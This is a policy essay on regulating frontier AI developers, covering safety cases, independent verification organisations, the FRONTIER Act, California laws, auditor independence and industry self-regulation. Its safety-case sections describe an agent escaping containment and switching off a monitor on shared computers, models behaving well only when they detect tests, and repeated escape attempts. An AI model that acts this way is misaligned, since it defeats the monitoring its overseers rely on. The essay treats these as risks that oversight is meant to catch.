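All of these laws use computing power to decide which models to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think regulation should target companies rather than models. They would apply frontier rules to any company whose yearly spending on AI research or computing power is above some amount.

A model's capabilities increasingly depend on the software around it and on how much computing power it uses while running. A developer could train several models just below a legal threshold for training compute and combine them into a system more powerful than any single model above it. The system would fall outside a law that counted each model's training separately, though a law based on company spending would still cover the developer. Computing also gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold eventually covers models far behind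 the frontier.

Some dangers aren't tied to a particular model. An employee might sabotage the systems that monitor agents, or a thief might steal a training method and use it elsewhere. Ball and Ramakrishnan want rules to cover a developer's activities as a whole. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way, and their risky products also change quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier companies in the United States, so a regulator could assign each one a permanent team that learns how the company works over several years, instead of starting again with every release.

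Rules based on company size can miss a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply. DeepSeek's low-cost reasoning model shows why lawmakers might worry about this, and the California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers may one day pose catastrophic risks. The law's main duties depend on both a company's revenue and the amount of computing used to train a model. This spares start-ups that pose little danger, but it can leave out a large company whose most dangerous system stays below the computing threshold.

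Companies above a spending threshold could be required to do anything from filing a yearly report to proving that a model is safe. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave the requirements open, and say that the chief task for now is to help policymakers and the public understand the risks.

### Safety cases

A developer can try to prove this with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It begins with a claim, such as "this training run is very unlikely to let an agent escape", and breaks it into smaller claims, each of which needs evidence, such as test results or records of past incidents.

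The context matters because a safety case for a chatbot that answers customers' questions wouldn't show that the same model is safe as an agent with access to the developer's own code. "Acceptably safe" also needs a definition. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, so somebody has to decide which risks are acceptable before a reviewer can approve the case.

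Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument that a developer could use.

- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe, even if it tries.
- The safeguards around the model would stop it.
- The model could cause a catastrophe but can be trusted not to.
- For much more powerful AI, other AI systems that have earned trust vouch for it.

The first argument is the easiest to check because testers can measure many capabilities, though tests may miss some of what a model can do. The argument no longer holds once models become capable enough. Developers then have to rely on safeguards or trustworthiness, which take much more alignment expertise to judge.

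Requiring safety cases would shift the burden of proof to developers. Under SB 53, a developer may release a model unless somebody can show that it broke the law, even if nobody knows whether the model is safe. If the law required a convincing safety case, the developer would have to wait until it had one, which would give it a reason to pay for better research. But if the standard of proof is impossible to meet, the requirement becomes a ban.

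OpenAI accepted part of this idea in September 2026, during its 11-day pause in training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it called for safety documentation to be required before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning could continue. In reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, and it sometimes learns to get the reward by cheating. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

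OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. Developers would remove rewards for cheating from the training data, attack their own restricted environments to find ways out, and keep records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can edit. A live monitor would alert an employee and automatically pause a dangerous run. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use of the model inside or outside the company.

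OpenAI also wants staff to imagine how a training run might go wrong before it starts, and to record their dissent. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve the run. These people understand the model, but they all work for the company that wants to train it. thezvi would also require approval from the board and ordinary technical staff, so that the decision doesn't depend on one level of management.

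Two months later OpenAI went further. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wanted all developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building systems beyond agreed levels of capability. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI didn't specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). It would put the burden of proof on developers but didn't specify who would decide whether they had met it.

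### Finding a hole in a safety case

Whoever decides needs more knowledge than it takes to follow an argument. Suppose a developer claims that an agent is very unlikely to escape during a training run. The developer estimates a 10% chance that the agent tries, a 2% chance that an attempt gets past containment, and a 5% chance that the monitor then fails to stop it. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of escape.

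The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the monitor works as well after the agent breaks containment as before. If the monitor's software runs on the same computers as the agent, an agent that breaks containment may be able to switch it off. If that raises the monitor's chance of failure from 5% to 80%, the chance of an escape becomes one in 625, or 16 times the original figure. A reviewer would need to know how the two systems are connected to find this mistake. The danger is plausible, given the monitoring flaw that METR and Redwood found at OpenAI.

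The reviewer would also have to question the 10%, because the real figure could be much higher if the model knew it was being tested. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, agreed in November 2026 to assess four related claims at OpenAI. The claims are that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't make them do so, that they haven't tried during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any such plan. If the claim about reasoning is false, a lack of suspicious reasoning in tests and internal use is much weaker evidence of what the models intended.

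thezvi worries about safety cases that list dangers and answer each in turn, because a more capable model may find a danger that nobody thought of. He also wants developers to count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if they prevent it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. Otherwise a company might present ten blocked escapes as evidence that its containment works, when they are also evidence that its model keeps trying to escape.

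### A weak plan, faithfully followed

Suppose a large developer publishes a poor plan under SB 53. Under the plan, the developer tests for dangerous biological knowledge with single questions, although real users can have long conversations. It will add strong safeguards only once a model can design a new pathogen without human help, but by then the model might already have helped a skilled attacker. It will consult outside experts "where appropriate", but it never judges this appropriate. The developer publishes all this honestly and does everything it promised.

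The company appears to have complied with SB 53, which requires it to describe its approach to each topic. A rival that promised much better tests and skipped one of them could face a fine, even if its model were safer. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less, or to word their promises so vaguely that nobody can prove they broke them.

One answer is to require minimum content. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found, in an older comparison of three companies' policies, that all three included conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards weren't good enough. A legislature could make such shared provisions compulsory without having to devise new ones. Making them compulsory would matter because Anthropic later dropped its pledge to pause. Even if the pledge had been in a framework under SB 53, the company could have dropped it by publishing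 the change and a justification.

Requiring minimum content partly returns to prescribing methods, and lawmakers would have to keep the requirements up to date. California's Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions in SB 53 each year, but only the legislature can adopt them. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general change those definitions directly. An agency with similar authority over minimum content could add a test for long conversations within months, if it had staff who knew the test was needed.

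Officials who don't know what a company should test can compare it with other companies. If four companies test long conversations and a fifth doesn't, even a generalist can ask the fifth why. But companies would have to report comparable results. OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, in a common scale of capability. InfoCom notes that OpenAI's chief scientist admits the figures are hard to compare between laboratories. It also notes that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures. Comparison also won't reveal a weakness that all the companies share.

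Employees can supply what the documents leave out. SB 53 forbids companies to retaliate against staff who report catastrophic risks, and requires anonymous reporting channels. This helps against the weak plan because a whistleblower can report a danger even if the company hasn't broken its own rules. An engineer might explain that the single-question tests miss most of what the model can do, which is the interpretation an outside official lacks. Bommasani and colleagues recommended combining whistleblower protection with outside evaluation in an approach they call "trust but verify". Whistleblower protection helps less at a company whose staff believe the plan is good.

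Incident reports can expose a bad plan that everyone at the company believed in, but raw counts are misleading. Suppose one company has 100 serious incidents a year and detects 80 of them, and another has 200 and detects 40. If both report honestly, the more dangerous company appears twice as safe. Officials therefore need to know how each company looks for incidents as well as how many it finds. The first report of the worst kind of disaster might also come too late to help.

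Each of these measures gives officials a better chance of noticing that the plan is weak, but California's officials can't order the company to improve it. The European AI Office can, because the AI Act requires providers to reduce systemic risks as well as to follow their own plans. To make the company improve its biological tests, the office's staff would have to recognise that single questions were inadequate and defend that judgement against the company's experts.

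## Outside auditors and who pays them

A government without such staff could have private specialists judge the plans at the developers' expense. Gillian Hadfield, now a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed this in 2019 under the name "regulatory markets".

### Regulatory markets

In a regulatory market, the government decides what outcome it wants, such as a limit on how much a model may help someone build a biological weapon. Private organisations apply for licences to check whether developers achieve it, and each must explain what tests it would run. Every developer must buy oversight from a licensed organisation. If an organisation does the job badly, the government takes away its licence and it loses all its customers. American bills call such a body an independent verification organisation (IVO).

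Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, argue that officials lack technical knowledge and companies lack the democratic authority to choose values for everyone else. (Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs.) In their design, the government chooses the acceptable risk and keeps the power to enforce, while private verifiers design and run the tests. This divides the four jobs, so no single body needs both the knowledge and the right incentives, as premise 4 assumes.

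Having several verifiers also spreads power. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball doubts that one licensing agency could cover all the risks of a general-purpose technology, and worries that both the industry and its opponents would put pressure on the agency. He would rather have a network of private organisations inspect the biggest developers.

Competition is supposed to make verifiers better and cheaper. A verifier that invents a faster test for dangerous biological knowledge can win customers with it. But a lenient verifier also saves developers time and money, so if officials can't tell a fast test from a lenient one, lenient verifiers will win customers too.

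### What the government would still have to know

Hadfield and Freedman describe their scheme as performance-based regulation, so it too is limited by the lack of a reliable test for alignment. Licensing more verifiers wouldn't create such a test, though it might encourage more people to work on one.

Officials would also have to judge the applicants' methods well enough to recognise a weak test, but this is much less work than checking the models directly. With five verifiers, officials would study and update five sets of methods instead of checking every new model from every developer, and they could borrow outside experts to do it.

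The hardest problem is knowing when a verifier has failed. Suppose a careful verifier leaves a 0.1% yearly chance of disaster at the companies it oversees, and a careless one leaves a 1% chance. The careless verifier still has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a disaster (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). An official who initially thought a verifier equally likely to be careful or careless would, after ten years without a disaster, still see a 48% chance that it was careless. So the threat of losing a licence works well against frequent failures but poorly against rare catastrophes, unless officials can inspect the verifier's work directly.

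### The federal bill

The main federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the US House in July 2026. A developer that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. A developer that has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period would also need an independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether the framework is good enough.

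The second kind of audit could catch a weak plan even if the company publishes it honestly and follows it faithfully. For this, the IVO needs a standard for "good enough". The bill requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and likelihood of each.

On one reading of the bill's test, a model with $50 billion of expected benefits could pass despite a 0.4% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is only $40 billion. The more useful a model is, the more dangerous it could be and still pass. The test also doesn't distinguish the people who would benefit from those who would suffer the disaster. Unless regulations made the standard more specific, an IVO would have to decide how to weigh deaths against economic growth, a choice Hadfield and Freedman want to leave to government.

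The bill would require a developer to let its IVO see unredacted records, use its systems and speak to its staff, and the IVO would have to report any limits on its access. The IVO would assess risks from internal use as well as from public release. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't hold back a finished report. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether the proposed fixes were enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would publish a redacted copy.

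A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if an IVO materially violated its own plan, lost its independence from the industry, or used obsolete methods. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This gives IVOs a reason to look hard for problems, but also to protect themselves with long lists of minor recommendations, which could bury the important ones.

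An IVO would have little to lose except its licence. The bill would protect it from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models it had assessed, unless someone could prove with clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without this protection, a small nonprofit might refuse to assess a model that could cause billions of dollars in damage. But an IVO that was merely careless would owe the victims nothing, whereas an insurer would have to pay its share of the claims.

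Fathom, which helped draft the bill, praises it for licensing competing organisations instead of writing one testing method into law. OpenAI also supports the IVO provision, according to CNBC (2026). A developer might support the provision because it wants skilled oversight, wants its rivals to follow the same rules, or expects to choose its own verifier, and its support alone doesn't show which.

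Even if Congress passed the bill soon, the IVOs' first reports could be more than 18 months away, longer than Anthropic took to issue five versions of its safety policy. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and would then need time to review applications. The largest developers would have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire an IVO.

The bill was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats will then control both chambers and are eager to investigate technology companies, but that their AI policy isn't yet clear.

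### What the states have done

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, including outside audits. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as examples of the kind of state law this clause targets. One national rule would spare developers overlapping audits. But if the federal system were lenient, no state could require a stricter audit of catastrophic risks.

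Connecticut enacted a pilot programme in spring 2026. According to AI Frontiers, the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs, and certification by one of them will help a company defend itself in a lawsuit but won't make it immune. Ohio legislators introduced a bill that would require courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the model.

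California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, when Governor Newsom approved it as Chapter 179 of the state's 2026 statutes, according to the legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The AI Frontiers essay says that the bill failed, but it describes an earlier version. In that version, the attorney general would have accredited private regulators, and a certified developer would have been legally presumed to have taken reasonable care. Legislators removed those provisions before they passed the bill.

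The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, is much milder. It gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors qualify as IVOs and how they lose that status. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. No developer has to hire an IVO. If somebody sues a developer over harm, an audit that met the standards will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

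A companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law. From 2029, they can't sell such audits without registering with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They may not take an audit if they have an interest that would impair their independence, or negotiate for a job with the company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would also have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before joining the company. Without that delay, an auditor can write a favorable report and start looking for a job at the company as soon as the audit ends.

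The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) cites an estimate that registration would cost $5 million to $10 million a year under the version of the bill then before the legislature. The upper figure equals the annual budget the US government's AI testing centre received.

California's SB 813 lets a developer pay its IVO reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, applies the same rule to yearly compliance audits and leaves conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary. These rules stop a developer from offering a bonus for a good report, but it can still switch auditors the next year if it gets a bad one.

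### Choosing one's own inspector

Suppose an auditor earns $10 million a year from one developer, and a critical report would lower its chance of being rehired from 90% to 40%. The report would then cost the auditor an average of $5 million in next year's fees alone, even though nobody has tied its pay to the audit's findings.

Letting developers choose their auditors causes trouble even if every auditor is honest, because of the unilateralist's curse. If a developer can talk to five auditors and hire any that seems satisfied, the most optimistic one decides. If the auditors had the same error rate as the five firms deciding on a release, at least one of them would miss a dangerous flaw 67% of the time.

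Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists makes the comparison in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. In the same article, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in".

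### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state already required many plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year, but each plant chose and paid its own. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

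They studied 473 plants over two years. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. The researchers changed several things for the others:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common fund.
- They sent independent engineers back to a random sample of the plants to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

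Under the old system, audit reports were nearly worthless. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, as one would expect if auditors wanted their clients to pass without raising suspicion.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. A lack of skill is therefore unlikely to explain the false reports, since the same people could take correct readings when they had a reason to.

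Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest improvement relative to how widely the plants' readings vary. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were also the most likely to face penalties if the regulator learned how much they actually polluted.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. But the earlier example shows why they would reinforce one another. Random assignment and a common fund remove the auditor's $5 million incentive to keep quiet. If the developer still chose and paid the auditor, a regulator that re-checked a fifth of all reports would need a $25 million penalty to offset that incentive, assuming the re-check always exposed a false report.

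### What carries over to AI

Paying auditors from a common fund would be easiest to apply to AI. A law could require every frontier developer to contribute, and a public body could pay the auditors. If five developers each paid $50 million a year, the fund would have $250 million, a small sum for companies that have each spent billions on AI. The contributions would have to be compulsory, because a developer that could withdraw its money after a bad report would have much the same influence over auditors as one that paid them directly.

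Random assignment is harder because auditors are few and have different skills. One group may study models' internal workings and another may attack the systems that monitor them, so a lottery might send the wrong one. A public body could still choose the auditor for the developer, or draw at random from the groups qualified for a particular job. Developers would object that this forces them to show their secrets to organisations they didn't pick, so the auditors would need good security and strict confidentiality rules.

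The main difference is in the re-checks. In Gujarat, a second engineer could take a reading from the same chimney. The amount of pollution might vary from day to day, but it was a physical quantity that both engineers knew how to measure.

A second team can repeat parts of an AI audit. It can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, whether a known jailbreak still works, or whether a monitor catches a simulated attack. It can also repeat many capability tests if the developer has kept the same version of the model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, which would be useful for all of these checks.

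Alignment is different because a second team has no true value to check the first team's report against. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, both teams will see good behaviour and be wrong. Their agreement would show that the first team had reported honestly, but not that the model was safe. If the teams disagreed, the regulator would need enough expertise to decide which had used the better method.

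This also weakens the penalties. If a re-check exposed a false report only one time in ten, the regulator in the example would need a penalty of $250 million instead of $25 million, which would bankrupt most evaluators. The small number of reports makes the problem worse. If five developers each had two reports a year, re-checking a fifth of the reports would mean only two re-checks a year across the industry.

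A regulator could partly get around this by training a model with a hidden flaw, giving it to the auditors along with several normal ones, and seeing who found the flaw. That would expose auditors who weren't trying and methods that didn't work. But an auditor that found an artificial flaw might still miss one that had developed naturally in a more capable model, so passing would be weaker evidence than a correct reading from a chimney.

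Gujarat's regulator also had a legal limit for each pollutant and the power to punish plants that exceeded it. A truthful report that a model is slightly more deceptive than the last one changes little if no law limits how deceptive a model can be.

The experiment therefore supports changing who chooses and pays AI auditors, because auditors who depend on the companies they audit can report falsely in any industry, not just in pollution. It gives much less reason to expect that honest auditors will find every dangerous model. Independence makes auditors willing to report what they know, but they may not know enough about alignment to recognize the danger.

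### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have begun to admit auditors without waiting for a law to require it. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised embedded evaluators employee-level access, which could in principle let them notice undocumented problems, such as a team skipping a test to meet a deadline. The voluntary accord that President Trump presented in late September 2026 also encourages companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

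Anthropic chose employees of Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards and assess its models' alignment. CNBC reports that Anthropic is paying for the work directly because it considers the work urgent. Direct payment is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and thinks the money should eventually come from government sources or from a pool, as it did in the Gujarat arrangement that worked.

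METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research* page, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. It has instead raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to CNBC, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. That makes METR less dependent on any developer's money, but it still can't do this kind of work without access, and a developer that dislikes a report can decline to give it access again.

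Auditors' small size is also a problem. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading developers employ thousands of people. Keeping four people at each of five companies all year would take 20 of METR's staff, leaving fewer than 30 for all other work, including developing new tests.

On 16 November OpenAI signed its first agreements, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi gives the terms:

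- **Apollo** has a team of six inside the company for four months, looking for signs that models might work against their developers.
- **METR** will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, and can set its own priorities within that run.
- **Transluce** has six weeks to examine whether OpenAI's alignment tests are any good. The two also intend a longer assessment in early 2027.
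- **Goodfire** will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers make improvements.

These are serious questions, and OpenAI chose groups with the skill to investigate them. But the evaluators have much less access than employees do. They can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. The agreement with METR is also narrower than the broad survey of misalignment that METR had proposed. None of the four groups is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which thezvi considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator.

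Auditors' rights to publish vary. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from them, but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Transluce can't publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though those may be OpenAI's most capable.

Apollo faces a further restriction on publishing what staff tell it. Suppose an engineer mentions that somebody switched off a monitor during a training run. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from the publication of unverified gossip, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence that embedding was supposed to reveal.

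More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators asked for stronger terms in a September letter. They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, and companies to give several outside groups the same access as their own safety staff. Having several groups would make it harder for a developer to rely on a single friendly one, and the groups could find errors in each other's work.

### The OpenAI dismissals

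Embedded evaluators also rely on employees willing to talk to them. About three weeks after promising to admit evaluators, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, all members of its safety and alignment teams. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research.

According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), three fired employees say the company used pretexts to punish them for speaking openly about safety or working with outside researchers. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of its intellectual property. Korbak says the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, and that he was given no details and nothing in writing. Wang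 says OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

OpenAI says that all three researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. It denies firing anyone for raising concerns. It also says it strongly agrees with the recommendations in a letter the three had sent to its safety leaders, which asked the company to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal account in which people familiar with the matter say the alleged offence was sharing confidential information with a safety organisation.

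The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. The former employees have described what OpenAI told them, but they have an interest in how people see the dismissals. OpenAI hasn't published evidence of specific violations, though it may have legal reasons not to. Both accounts could be partly true if the company enforced a real rule more harshly against people whose outside contacts it disliked.

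The dismissals can discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, whichever account is right. Balesni reported that former colleagues were afraid to speak and thought the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. An engineer who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong can't be sure which conversations with METR are safe, so the easiest response is to say less. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing precise rules on what staff may tell evaluators.

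The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to give their independent verification organizations (IVOs) access to staff. An engineer who answered an IVO's questions would then be helping the company comply with the law instead of risking annoying it. An IVO could also report any obstruction to the federal government, which could seek a fine of up to $1 million a day.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a legal requirement, which makes it harder for assessors to get support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan, by contrast, worries that voluntary tests may be a performance to reassure the public. Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether California should require embedded evaluators and set a standard for an adequate audit. Without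 such a standard, developers could meet a requirement with an evaluator who sees very little.

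## Industry bodies that regulate their own members

Developers could write the standard for an adequate audit themselves, since they know best what an auditor would need to see. Companies in other industries have regulated themselves in three main ways. Some made voluntary promises, some formed associations that wrote common rules but couldn't punish anyone, and some joined a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), which writes and enforces rules for its members. In the strongest form of SRO, the law requires every company in the industry to join, and a government agency supervises the organisation.

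All three arrangements draw on the companies' knowledge, which helps with governments' lack of expertise, but they differ in how they deal with competition. A promise doesn't reduce the pressure to race. An association at least tells each company what its rivals have agreed to, which may be enough if they all want to be careful as long as the others are. A compulsory SRO can punish careless companies enough to remove the advantage they gain from carelessness.

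Even a perfect agreement among developers would leave out everyone else's interests, as the common rule did in Gan's example, so someone outside the industry still has to insist on the safety that benefits the public.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

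The accord is one page long. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the four steps that each company promised to take:

- Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they don't hack into other systems.
- Give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works.
- Have an independent auditor or evaluator check it too.
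- Have an independent committee of the board oversee the work and make sure that problems get fixed.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The text says only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". A company that claimed to have controls it lacked might violate the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, which applies regardless of the accord.

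The companies also kept control of the content. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document provides for no common auditor or testing method. The auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a weak control would pass if it worked as designed. Each company can also choose its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old system.

On 3 December administration officials met the signatories to discuss putting the accord into practice. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January as well. These deadlines are useful because a journalist can ask in January which auditor each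 company hired, though a company that has hired nobody will face only embarrassment.

The Biden administration had tried something similar. It collected voluntary commitments from 15 companies in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). Those promises didn't satisfy legislators for long. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a wave of state laws since then, prompted partly by concern about break-ins by AI agents.

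The 2026 signatories also agreed to meet regularly and develop safety standards together. If they do, the result will be close to an industry association without sanctions, an arrangement chemical manufacturers have tried for decades.

### What happened in the chemical industry

The main American chemical trade association started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes it as a response to the industry's poor public image. Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of several American trade associations and found that such codes appear only in industries that people see as untrustworthy, inherently unsafe or lacking self-control.

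A code like this can fail for several reasons. A company outside the association may benefit from the industry's better reputation without following the code (free riding). The worst polluters may be the most eager to join because they have the most to gain from looking respectable (adverse selection). Once a company has joined, it may stop trying (moral hazard).

An industry association with no legal powers can't take away more from a member than membership is worth. Suppose cleaner equipment would cost a chemical company $10 million a year, and the reputation it gains from membership is worth $4 million a year. If nobody checks its emissions, the company profits most by joining and changing nothing. The association could threaten to expel it, but expulsion would cost the company only $4 million a year, less than the equipment would.

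In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested Responsible Care by comparing its members with chemical companies that hadn't joined. The members did not improve faster than the non-members. The comparison was needed because the whole industry was getting cleaner, so anyone who looked only at the members might have credited the programme for their falling pollution. Lenox attributed the industry-wide improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

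Companies chose whether to join, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment like the one in Gujarat. Non-members might also have copied members' practices, which would hide some of the programme's benefit. But economists who later compared members' plants with others also found no reduction in pollution from membership. In several of their comparisons, air pollution from members' plants, weighted by toxicity, rose by 7–9% relative to the other plants.

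By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its Responsible Care codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. The White House accord improves on the original Responsible Care by including outside verification from the start, but it still has no sanctions.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

American nuclear operators have a stronger body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they created after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Thomas points out that neither direct regulation nor insurance had prevented the accident. The institute sends teams of experienced nuclear staff to inspect its members' plants.

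Operators care about each other's safety because an accident at one plant can turn the public and the government against all of them. In a hypothetical industry of ten operators, an accident at one would cost it $10 billion and each of the others $3 billion. A precaution that costs $200 million and lowers the chance of an accident at one plant by a percentage point would save its operator only $100 million in expected losses, so the operator would skip it. But it would save the other nine $270 million between them, so they have good reason to inspect the plant and put pressure on its operator.

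The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, adds to the institute's peer pressure. It monitors the same plants closely and can shut one down. Insurers have money at stake too, although Thomas notes that the whole pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner. The operators set up the institute while much else was changing in their industry, so it is hard to say how much it has improved safety by itself.

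Frontier developers share some of this exposure. A catastrophe at one company might lead Congress to stop them all. But most American electricity companies in 1979 served separate areas, so one could help another without losing customers to it. When an AI company gets into trouble, its rivals may gain customers. They would also learn valuable secrets by inspecting it, so it has a reason to keep them out. Only a very bad accident would give AI companies as much reason as nuclear operators to police each other, and a body set up after that accident would be too late to prevent it.

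### Compulsory membership on Wall Street

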